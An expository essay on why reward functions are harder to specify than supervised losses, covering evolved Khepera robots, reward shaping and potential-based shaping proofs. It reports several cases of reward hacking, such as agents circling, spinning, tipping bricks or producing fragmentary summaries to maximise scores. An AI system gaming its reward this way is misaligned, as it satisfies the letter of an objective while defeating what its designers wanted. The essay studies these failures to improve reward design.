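The problem predates deep reinforcement learning. *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (Floreano and Mondada, 1994) describes experiments with Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot 55 mm across with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby walls. Its small neural network was trained with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The algorithm starts with 80 random settings of the network's weights, lets the robot drive for 80 actions with each setting, and scores each one with a fitness function. Higher-scoring settings get more copies in the next generation, and the algorithm mixes and slightly alters the copies. The designer writes the fitness function instead of a reward function, and the search favours whatever scores highest, as in reinforcement learning.

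Their fitness function was

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

Every quantity lies between 0 and 1. V is the average rotation speed of the wheels, regardless of direction. Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, which reaches 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions. The reading of the most active sensor, i, rises as the robot approaches a wall.

Each factor blocks one way of scoring well without exploring. Without V, the robot could park in the open. Without the middle factor, it could spin in place, and without the last, it could race into a wall. The factors are multiplied, so the score is zero if any factor is zero. The table shows what happens if the designer leaves out the middle factor or only the square root.

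| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | V(1 − i) | V(1 − Δv)(1 − i) | V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spinning in the open at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circling in the open, inner wheel at 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Straight at full speed, in the open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight at full speed, at a wall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

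Without the middle factor, a robot that spins in the open would get a perfect score. In practice, it would outscore a robot that drives straight, which will come near walls as it travels.

Mondada and Floreano report in *Evolution of neural control structures* that they first used V(1 − i), which they thought best indicated the behaviour they wanted. The robots evolved to drive in circles slightly smaller than the largest open space in the environment. The researchers then added a factor for straightness and tried several versions before settling on the square root, which sharply lowers the score for even a slight curve. Because V(1 − i) scores spinning in place as highly as driving in a wide circle, someone who studied it beforehand could have foreseen that behaviours other than driving straight might score well, but not which one the search would find.

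With the full formula, the best robots in the early generations crept straight ahead at about 2 mm per second, out of a possible 80, while most of the others rotated in place. Creeping makes V only about 0.025, but that still beats spinning at full speed, which now scores zero. By about the 50th generation, the best robots drove smooth laps of the corridor and never touched the walls.

After that the robots only got faster, but even after 200 generations they did not exceed 48 mm per second. The network read its sensors every 300 milliseconds. At full speed, the robot would have moved 24 mm between readings, and the corridor's narrowest point was only 25 mm wider than the robot. Floreano and Mondada hadn't specified a safe speed, so the search was free to find one, which it did, just as it had earlier been free to settle on driving in circles.

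### A battery instead of a straightness factor

In a later experiment, described in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada went back to V(1 − i), although they knew that a robot could score reasonably well by spinning far from the walls. This time they changed the robot's circumstances by giving it a simulated battery that ran out after 50 steps and a charging area under a lamp in one corner of the arena. Driving onto the area refilled the battery at once, and a robot could run for up to 150 steps. The final score was the sum of the step scores divided by 150.

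A robot that spun in the middle of the arena could now score at most 50/150, or 0.33, before its battery died. After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best robot crossed the arena in nearly straight lines and usually returned to the charger with about a tenth of its charge left. The fitness function had no term for driving straight or reaching the charger.

The method did not transfer easily to an arena with obstacles. When Floreano and Mondada included them from the start, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. When they added the obstacles later, in an experiment that took almost 1,000 hours, the resulting robots could reach it from only a few starting positions.

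### The same task with a driver's steering as labels

Someone who can drive the robot by remote control can train the network without a reward function. The network learns to predict the driver's steering angle from each camera image, with squared error as the loss. This is the simplest form of imitation learning.

Suppose the driver steers straight in 80% of the frames, 20 degrees to the left in 10% and 20 degrees to the right in 10%. A network that always steers 20 degrees to the left, and so drives in a circle, has an average loss of

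0.8 × 20² + 0.1 × 0² + 0.1 × 40² = 480

The loss is zero for a network that copies the driver. If the network circles, every frame in which the driver went straight adds to the loss, so training moves the weights away from circling. The designer doesn't have to anticipate circling or write a term to penalize it.

A low loss still doesn't guarantee safe driving. A network that always steers straight has a loss of only 80, but it hits the first obstacle in its path. Squared error can also cause a collision by averaging the driver's choices, just as it produced grey pixels in the video example. If the driver passes a box on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the prediction with the lowest loss is to steer straight into the box.

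The labels also limit what the robot can learn. Some researchers generate labels automatically, for example from three-dimensional scans, but Xie and colleagues object that a policy trained this way is "essentially bounded by the label generating strategy". Mondada and Floreano compared their evolved Khepera robot with a well-known hand-designed controller, the Braitenberg vehicle, in which each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the other. When sensors on both sides respond equally, as in a corner, the two effects cancel and the robot stops. The evolved network, which also took its own previous outputs as input, never got stuck in their tests. If they had used the Braitenberg vehicle's wheel speeds as labels, a network with zero loss would have stopped in the same corners. Mondada and Floreano add that strictly supervised training is difficult for autonomous robots because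 the correct output can't always be obtained or computed.

Floreano and Mondada see less contrast between the two approaches. They argue that a fitness function tailored to one precise task differs little from the tuned objective of a supervised network, because the experimenter dictates the behaviour in both cases. A term for straight driving does resemble a label in this respect, because the designer has already decided what good driving looks like and built that decision into the score. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, similarly found that many fitness functions for obstacle avoidance strongly favour a solution the researchers already knew. But a straightness term describes only one feature of good driving, while the driver's labels cover every recorded frame.

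### Whether circling is a failure

The hobbyist accepted that the circles were correct given the problem as stated, which was to drive for as long as possible without a collision. Nelson and colleagues point out that navigation, strictly speaking, means travelling to and from specified places, and the hobbyist's robot had no place to go. The successful Khepera in the first experiment, which drove laps of a ring-shaped corridor, had no destination either. Its laps differ from the circles on the rug because people wanted the laps.

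The hobbyist may have forgotten half of the task when writing the first reward, but that explanation fits the other cases less well. Mondada and Floreano had specified both speed and avoidance and believed that this captured what they wanted. Xie and colleagues had anticipated spinning and blocked it. Circling is therefore a failure of specification, not of the learning algorithm, whenever the designer wanted the robot to explore.

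Circling and driving somewhere earn the same reward until the robot is also rewarded for reaching a destination. In *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), a navigation robot earns 2,000 for reaching its goal and loses 200 for a collision. It also receives a small penalty for changing heading, which comes to about 0.03 for a full circle if the angle is in radians. The goal reward therefore discourages circling far more than the heading penalty does.

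A robot can learn to turn in place even when it has a destination. *Sight Over Site* (2025) describes a robot that had to find and inspect a target and earned a positive reward for facing it. During training, the robot often stood still and rotated back and forth, collecting that reward until time ran out. The designers added a reward term for forward progress. A simulated bicycle and a boat in a racing game also learned to go in circles, although both had a destination.

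A designer who adds a destination must also decide how much a collision matters compared with arriving. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated cars earn 1 for reaching a target and lose 0.75 for each collision and each time they leave the road. A car that circles safely gets 0, while a car that hits another one and then arrives gets 0.25, so this reward ranks one collision plus an arrival above never arriving. The designers remove each car from the scene when it reaches its target, because what it should do after that is "ill-defined".

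## Why a reward is harder to specify than a loss

The case that a reward is harder to specify than a loss rests on four premises:

1. A label gives the right output, while a reward only scores what the agent did. A reward function must therefore put all behaviours in the right order, including those that nobody imagined.
2. Rewards add up over time, so a designer who judges each step separately can get the total badly wrong.
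3. The agent's choices determine which situations get scored, so training leads it to the places where the reward is too generous. A fixed dataset has no such effect.
4. Designers usually don't know the highest possible return, so an unexpectedly high score may mean success or a loophole.

Each premise has exceptions, and for some tasks they make the reward the easier of the two to write.

### Ranking a million policies

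An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, since each policy picks one action per state. A designer who knows the right action in every state can single out one policy with ten labels. A loss that counts mismatches with those labels then ranks all the others. Thirty policies differ from the labelled one in a single state, 405 differ in two, and 59,049 differ in all ten. The designer doesn't need to check this ranking, because the labelled policy always ranks first.

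A reward function for the same environment consists of 40 numbers, one for each state and action. It also ranks the million policies, but to find the top one, the designer has to work out how the environment responds to each action and add up the rewards that follow. Real tasks are much larger. Roy notes that the number of possible behaviours often grows exponentially with the length of an episode. With 4 actions and 20 steps, more than a trillion action sequences are possible. A designer pictures a few scenarios in which the reward encourages the right behaviour, but the agent then reaches others the designer did not picture, where the same reward can be counterproductive.

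If training always found the best policy, the reward would only have to rank that policy first. But training often stops short of it, so the reward also has to correctly rank the mediocre policies along the way, though not every possible policy. This ranking mattered for the half-trained robot, which scored better by circling than by exploring.

Sometimes no reward ranks behaviors in the right order, as Abel and colleagues proved. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and should keep to the same side in both, whether left or right. If the reward depends only on the room and the side, the return is one number for the first room plus one for the second. The returns for left-left and right-right then add up to the same total as the returns for left-right and right-left, so the two good routes can't both score higher than the two bad ones. The designer can get around this by asking for left-left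 only, or by including the robot's first choice in the state. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that checks whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment.

### When success is easier to describe than the right action

Designers often find it easier to write down what counts as success than what to do in every situation. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2002), a robot had to drive to a target about three metres away without hitting an obstacle. The robot moved at a constant speed, and the learning program controlled how fast it turned. The run ended with a reward of 1 if the robot reached the target or −1 if it hit the obstacle, and the reward was 0 at all other times.

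The alternative was to program the turning speed for every combination of sensor readings. Smart and Kaelbling had seen novice programmers take up to a week to write a good program for the simpler task of following a wall. Their robot learned to avoid the obstacle in about two hours and eventually did so about as well as their best attempts with a joystick.

But the reward alone was not enough. At first, a person drove the robot with the joystick while the learning program recorded each run, and the program needed fifteen of these runs before it could get the robot to the target. To test learning without these runs, Smart and Kaelbling simulated a robot that steered at random, with no obstacle and the target straight ahead at the start.

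| Starting distance | Runs that reached the target within a week | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 46.2% | 2.0 hours |
| 2 m | 25.0% | 6.2 hours |
| 3 m | 18.7% | 6.5 hours |

The real robot's battery would not have lasted six and a half hours. Someone still had to use joystick runs to show the robot where the reward was. These runs were not labels in the usual sense, because the program did not copy them, and the trained robot outperformed every one of them.

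Smart and Kaelbling limit their claim to sparse rewards and consider dense ones much harder to write. Their example of a dense reward is the sum of the distances to the obstacles divided by the distance to the goal. They did not train on it, and a quick calculation suggests it would have gone wrong. A robot half a metre from the target, with the only obstacle about 2 metres away, would earn about 4 per step. With their discount factor of 0.9, circling the target at that distance forever would be worth about 40, while reaching it would end the run.

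In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume more generally that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. They mention yes-or-no questions as an exception. Anyone who can tell whether a "yes" is correct already knows the answer. Image classification is similar. To mark the answer "cat" as right or wrong, a person has to recognise what is in the photograph, and might as well write the label. The label is also more informative, because learning that "cat" is wrong still leaves 999 of 1,000 categories possible.

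Board games are the clearest case in favour of rewards. The forum essay *We need a field of reward function design* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. With the signs swapped, the same program would become extremely good at losing. No one could have written the correct move for every position. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, says Atari games are popular with researchers partly because the built-in scores save them from having to define a reward. But a built-in score is exact only if a high score is what the designer wants. In the boat race, the game gave points for collecting power-ups, but the designers wanted the boat to finish. Leike and colleagues point out that tasks such as answering emails or running a business have no built-in score.

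### When the labels are wrong

One may object that supervised learning only moves the specification problem into the labels. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a tool that Amazon developed to rate résumés from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had hired, so the tool learned to favour applicants who resembled them. After several months, engineers discovered that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice.

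Changing the loss formula would not have helped, because the labels recorded whom the company had hired, while the company wanted to know who would be good at the job. Testing the tool on more of the company's hiring records would not have exposed the problem either, because they had the same bias. Rudner and Toner treat this as the same kind of failure as a badly chosen reward.

However, they also observe that machine learning has made the most progress on tasks where a good-enough proxy is easy to find, such as image classification and predicting the next word of a text. In both, people can supply the right output without explaining it. Almost anyone can point out the traffic lights in a photograph, but very few could write a formula that detects them. Leike and colleagues argue that reward functions are difficult to design partly because the user often has only an implicit understanding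 of the objective. Labels can convey that understanding through examples, whereas a handwritten reward needs an explicit rule.

In hiring, by contrast, nobody has the right answers, because the company never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done. A label is then as much a proxy as a reward would be, and supervised learning loses its advantage. The designer can still read the old decisions to see what the tool will imitate, whereas a policy that maximises a faulty reward may do something nobody has done before.

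### How small rewards add up

Suppose a walking robot earns 0.1 for every step it stays upright and 5 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying upright forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so even a robot right next to the goal gets a higher discounted return by staying out of it. The two rewards can still seem sensible when considered separately, because reaching the goal earns fifty times as much as staying upright for one step.

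The size of the problem depends on the discount factor.

| Discount factor γ | Value of 0.1 per step for ever | Bonus per step at which the goal stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.005 |

Penalties add up in the same way. Irpan repeats a colleague's story about an agent that had to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Inside the room, the agent often received negative rewards and rarely received positive ones, so it learned to leave as quickly as possible.

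A supervised loss is easier to specify partly because the loss on one photograph does not depend on the network's answer to another. The designer can therefore check the penalty for each mistake separately.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people account for the way reward adds up over many steps. The 30 participants, most of them PhD students, had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the agent to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry.

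The participants had to choose just four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each participant's rewards and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as any policy could. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions passed. But 53% failed for at least one placement, usually when the food and water were far apart.

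One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. This reasoning led to the following reward function.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The order matches the participant's reasoning, but the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids. The agent has only a 0.9⁹ = 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty. If it gets there in time, it can eat for about nine steps at 1.0 each, but then it must walk back at −1.0 per step. By a rough count, an agent that keeps making these trips averages slightly less than zero per step, while one that keeps drinking gets about 0.3.

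Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants judged how good each state was by itself, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant in the smaller group explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. Yet the same participant submitted a function that gave a reward of 0.5 for exactly that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. Judging each state by itself would be correct with γ = 0, when only the next reward counts, but an agent trained that way would have no reason to walk to the food.

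The experiment also supports the opposite view, because a correct reward function was easy to write: 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from it, so the participants created much of the difficulty themselves by trying to help the agent. Labelling would have meant giving the right action for 64 states in each of 12 placements, or 768 labels, although a short rule could have generated them. Booth and colleagues tested only one environment and had no comparison group that wrote labels.

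In another experiment, they trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how well the agents avoided hunger during training. The rankings for discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Part of this difference reflects how quickly the agents learned, rather than what the best policy was. Still, a designer who finds good rewards by trial and error may have to start again after changing the discount factor. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function.

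Published research has similar problems. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks for common errors to reward functions from papers on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. The article says its lessons also apply to cost functions and performance metrics.

### How the agent chooses what gets scored

Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes the data of supervised learning as closed and stationary, and the data of reinforcement learning as open and dynamic. This difference affects how much harm a scoring mistake can do. Suppose a reward is correct in 999 out of 1,000 situations and 10 points too high in the last one. In a fixed dataset where every situation is equally common, the mistake raises the average score by 0.01. But an agent that can find the faulty situation and stay there gets 10 extra points on every step.

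Small random errors in the reward can also matter, even if they average to zero. Suppose many policies are equally good, but each one's measured return includes such an error. Training selects the policy with the highest measured return, which is likely to be one whose return was overestimated.

| Number of policies compared | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
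| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

In reality, similar policies tend to get similar errors, so a search over a million policies makes far fewer than a million independent comparisons. But the effect is in the same direction, and a more thorough search makes it larger.

Supervised training also selects one network from many candidates, and that network may have a low loss because of chance patterns in the training data. The designer can find this out by testing the network on new labelled examples. Testing an agent on new episodes with the same reward doesn't reveal a mistake in the reward, because the same mistake affects the new scores. Someone has to judge the agent's behaviour in another way.

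The same difficulty affects rewards that a network learns from data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees a policy close to the best one. In practice, a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy much worse than the best one, mainly because training the policy changes which situations it encounters.

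But an agent can only exploit a mistake that it finds. Irpan considers reward hacking the exception and thinks that agents more often get stuck with a poor policy because they explored too little. His example is a simulated two-legged robot whose reward was its forward speed. It learned to flip over and push itself along on its back. Running upright would have earned more, so the reward wasn't at fault. Irpan guesses that the robot first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, then that flipping earned even more, and that by then moving on its back was easier to learn than getting up. So strange behaviour alone doesn't show that a reward is wrong. Irpan was writing from experience in 2018 and did not count cases. Roy notes that rewards seem to become harder to specify as algorithms become more capable.

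### Predictors that change their own data

A network trained by supervised learning can also affect its future data once people act on its outputs. Researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose a navigation app predicts how many minutes a certain road will take, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. If the app predicts f minutes, the actual time is

y = 40 − 0.5f

If the app predicts 20 minutes, many drivers choose the road and the trip takes 30. The company retrains the network on these data, and it predicts 30. Fewer drivers come, and the trip takes 25 minutes. After the next retraining, the network predicts 25 and the trip takes 27.5. The predictions eventually settle at about 26.7 minutes, which matches the actual time. If drivers reacted so strongly that each extra predicted minute cut the actual time by more than a minute, every round of retraining would make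 the error larger.

The dataset is therefore not always independent of the network. But within each round, training treats the recorded travel times as fixed, so a prediction doesn't get a lower squared error for making tomorrow's traffic easier to predict. That would change if the company tried out many versions of the app on real drivers and kept the one with the smallest error. That version might have the smallest error because it steers drivers into a predictable pattern. The company would then be choosing a policy by its results, as in reinforcement learning, even if it trained each version on an ordinary loss.

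Recommendation systems are a real example. Rudner and Toner describe how social media platforms select content to keep users engaged, as measured by clicks or time spent on the site. Disinformation and extremist content appear to be very engaging for some users, so the systems learn to show it to those users. What users see then affects what they click on next, whether engineers trained the system with a loss for predicting clicks or a reward for getting them.

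### When the best possible score is unknown

The designer of a classifier knows that the loss can't fall below zero, or below the entropy of the labels if they are ambiguous. The highest possible return is harder to know, because finding it usually means solving the task. A simple upper limit may not help much. The robot that Xie and colleagues trained could get a return of 35 out of a possible 40 by driving skilfully or by driving in a tight circle.

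Leike and colleagues contrast two kinds of unexpected behaviour. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in the program's favour. Other agents have earned high scores by exploiting a bug in a simulator. Both kinds of behaviour raise the return, so designers can't use the return to tell them apart. In Go, people could recognise the move as brilliant because winning was exactly what they wanted.

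Irpan gives an example of a misleading score. In 2017, researchers at Salesforce trained a network to summarise news articles, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning to maximise ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. The resulting model had the highest ROUGE score, but its summaries broke up into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The researchers, who could see the problem only by reading the summaries, chose a different model.

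Knowing the maximum doesn't always help either. The hobbyist's robot reached the highest possible return by circling, and a classifier can get close to the lowest possible loss through a shortcut. An unknown maximum makes a bad reward harder to notice, but it doesn't explain why good rewards are hard to write. People often notice bad rewards anyway. Rudner and Toner write that the simplest failures, such as a simulated robot that exploits a bug, usually become obvious long before anyone uses the system. They worry more about subtle effects that appear only over a long time or at large scale.

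### Which tasks make the reward harder

A reward is harder to specify than a loss when people can supply the right output but a program can't check whether the result is good. It is easier to specify when a program can detect success but people don't know the right actions.

| | A program can detect success | No program can reliably detect success |
|---|---|---|
| People can supply the right output | Driving past an obstacle to a marked spot | Finding traffic lights in a photograph, driving well in traffic |
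| People can't supply the right output | Winning at Go | Choosing whom to hire, running a business |

For the tasks in the top left, either labels or a reward can work, and the choice depends on whether demonstrations or practice runs are easier to obtain. Labels are better suited to the tasks in the top right, and a reward is better suited to Go. For hiring and running a business, labels and rewards are both proxies, and neither has a clear advantage.

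How much a mistake matters depends on what the agent can do. Leike and colleagues note that an agent that selects music has fewer ways to cause damage than one that cleans a room, and that a single robot arm is more constrained than an agent with internet access. An agent with more options also has more ways to earn a high return that the designer hasn't considered.

A task can also move from the left of the table towards the right. Smart and Kaelbling's program could detect when the robot reached the target, but a robot steering at random from three metres away usually failed to reach it in a week. If nobody can demonstrate the task with a joystick, the designer may add smaller rewards along the way, and then has to work out their combined effect.

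## Hints added to the reward, and how they change the task

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for placing one block on top of another and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward specifies the task correctly, but the robot may learn nothing from it. In the policy-gradient formula, the return multiplies every change to the policy's weights, so an episode with a return of zero leaves the weights unchanged. The robot starts to learn only after it has stacked the blocks by accident.

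That accident may be very rare. If stacking takes ten correct choices in a row, with four actions to choose from each time, a robot that acts at random succeeds about once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts. If the designer also rewards the robot for getting the first five choices right, a random robot earns that reward about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts. Once it has learned the first half, it needs about another 1,024 attempts to find the second, so the hint cuts the search from about a million attempts to about two thousand.

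A reward with many such hints is called dense, and most designers use dense rewards. But the agent maximises its total reward, including the hints, so a hint can change which behaviour is best.

### The height of a brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot arm that had to stack one Lego brick on another. One hint rewarded the height of the brick's bottom face, to encourage the arm to lift the brick, but the arm raised that face by tipping the brick over.

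The hint gives the same reward for turning the first brick over as for stacking it, because both raise its bottom face to the same height. If both bricks are 3 cm high, that face is 3 cm above the table whether the first brick stands on the second or lies upside down on the table. Turning the brick over is also easier, because it takes neither a firm grip nor careful aim.

Measuring the height of the brick's centre would fix this, since the centre is at 1.5 cm when the brick is upside down and 4.5 cm when it is stacked. But a robot that holds the brick 20 cm above the table would then earn more than one that stacks it.

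Popov and colleagues also tried rewards for completing stages of the task. In one version, the robot earns 0.125 for being close to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for completing the stack. The rewards increase with each stage, but their effect depends on what happens after the robot succeeds. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, holding the brick forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25. If the robot keeps earning 1 per step while the bricks stay stacked, stacking is worth 100. If stacking ended the episode after a single reward of 1, the robot would get a higher return by holding the brick.

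*Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later paper on robot stacking, treats the hints as separate sub-tasks. One rewards the arm for opening its gripper, and another rewards it for lifting the red object, in proportion to the object's height. The main task has its own sparse reward, which the robot earns only if the red object rests on the blue one and the gripper is at least 10 cm away. A robot that holds the red object high in the air therefore scores well on lifting but earns nothing on the main task. Separating the rewards this way follows the same principle as Knox's advice to keep hints in a separate function.

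### A bicycle with a reward for approaching its goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. To speed up learning, they used reward shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology in which a trainer rewards steps towards the desired behaviour. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They remark that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

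Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to the goal. If it circles its starting point at a radius of 30 metres, its distance from the goal varies between 970 and 1,030 metres. Each loop brings it 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres further away.

| Rule for riding away | Points for approaching | Points for riding away | Net reward per loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +60 | 0 | +60 |
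| Penalty of 1 per metre | +60 | −60 | 0 |

Riding to the goal earns 1,000 points in total, while 17 loops earn 1,020. A bonus for arriving only raises the number of loops needed to earn more than riding to the goal. With a bonus of 10,000 points, it takes 184 loops.

These totals leave out discounting, which makes circling less attractive. Each loop is about 188 metres long, so circling earns 0.32 points per metre, compared with 1 point per metre for riding straight to the goal. If the bicycle covers one metre per step and γ = 0.99, the straight ride is worth about 100 points and circling at most about 45. Circling would then be worse than riding straight, but still much better than falling over, the likely alternative for an agent that can barely steer.

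Klassen reduces the problem to four places in a row, with the goal after the last one. Each move between places earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds a hint of 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forwards now earns 2 and a move backwards still earns −1, so a detour forwards and back earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes straight from the first place to the goal earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. With one detour it earns 107, and with two it earns 108, so the agent can always earn more by adding another detour before it reaches the goal.

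### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of hint that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus the hint

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

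Klassen gives the four places in a row potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and gives the goal a potential of 9 as well. Without discounting, the hint is 3 for a move forwards and −3 for a move backwards. Each move also has its original reward of −1, so going forwards and back gives a total of 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without hints.

The general argument is a short piece of algebra. Over three steps, the discounted hints add up to

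[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, whatever route the agent has taken, the hints add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ = 1 and the agent returns to where it started, the two terms are equal and the loop earns nothing. If γ is less than 1 and the agent carries on forever, the first term shrinks to zero, as long as the potentials are bounded. This leaves

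return with hints = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proves that the ranking is preserved for mediocre behaviours as well as the best one, provided that those being compared have the same distribution of starting states.

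With discounting, a hint can seem to reward the bicycle for doing nothing. Suppose the bicycle stands still 100 metres from the goal, γ = 0.99, and the potential is minus the distance in metres. The hint is then −0.99 × 100 + 100 = 1 per step, so standing still forever earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in hints. Riding to the goal also earns a discounted total of 100, because the potential rises from −100 to 0, so the hints favour neither choice.

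A second proof, which Klassen sets out in full, looks at one action at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. It equals the reward for this step plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

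Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation with R + F as the reward and Q* − Φ in place of Q*, so the hints lower the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). For the robot three moves from its charging dock, driving off at once is worth 6.2, and waiting one step first is worth 0.9 × 6.2 = 5.58. If its state has a potential of 4, these values become 2.2 and 1.58, and driving off at once is still better.

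Ng and colleagues also prove that any added reward without this form can make the wrong policy best in some environment, and they trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to such rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to designers who already know certain things about how the environment responds. A hint without this form can still be harmless in some environments. In Klassen's row of places, the plain hint of 3 would do no damage if the agent could only move forwards.

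### The limits of the theorem

The theorem guarantees that the best policies for the original reward remain the best, whether or not that reward is right. If the apartment robot's original reward contains only a collision penalty, driving in circles still ties for the best score, whatever potential the designer adds.

Shaping doesn't guarantee faster learning either. The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*(s), the highest expected return from each state. With Φ = V*, the best action in every state has a value of 0 and worse actions have negative values, which makes the task easy to learn. But a designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess.

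Ng and colleagues made such guesses for an agent that crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They assumed that each attempt brings the agent about 0.8 cells closer to the goal on average, so a state ten cells away gets a potential of −10/0.8 = −12.5. In a harder version, the agent has to collect four flags in order on its way to the goal. If the five legs take about 40 steps in total, their formula gives a potential of −36 before the first flag and −28 after it. Each flag raises the potential by 8, and the state records which flags the agent has, so the agent can't collect the same one repeatedly.

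A poorly chosen potential can slow learning. Suppose a wall separates a robot from its charging dock, and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the dock. Driving up to the wall earns positive hints, while the first part of the detour earns negative ones. The detour is still the best policy, but the robot may take longer to find it than without hints. For several algorithms, adding the hints has the same effect as starting the agent with the potentials as its forecasts of return, and inaccurate forecasts take time to correct.

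The end of an episode also needs care, because if γ = 1 and the episode ends after T steps, the term Φ(s_T) remains in the sum of the hints. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, a robot that starts 100 metres away and crashes one metre short receives hints totalling 99, while one that stays where it is receives none. The designer can prevent this by giving every way of ending the episode the same potential, usually zero.

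*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that reports of faster learning come mostly from grid worlds and other simple systems. Most successful robots have instead learned from direct hints, which lack the guarantee, so their designers have to check the effect of the hints in some other way.

### Means mistaken for ends

Many hints reward a state because it leads to something good. A state's reward is what the designer gives the agent for being there, while its value also includes the rewards the agent can expect afterwards. For a student who dislikes exams, sitting an exam that leads to a degree has a negative reward but a high value.

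Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a proxy reward confuses the two. Their smallest example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε per step.
- The instrumental state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
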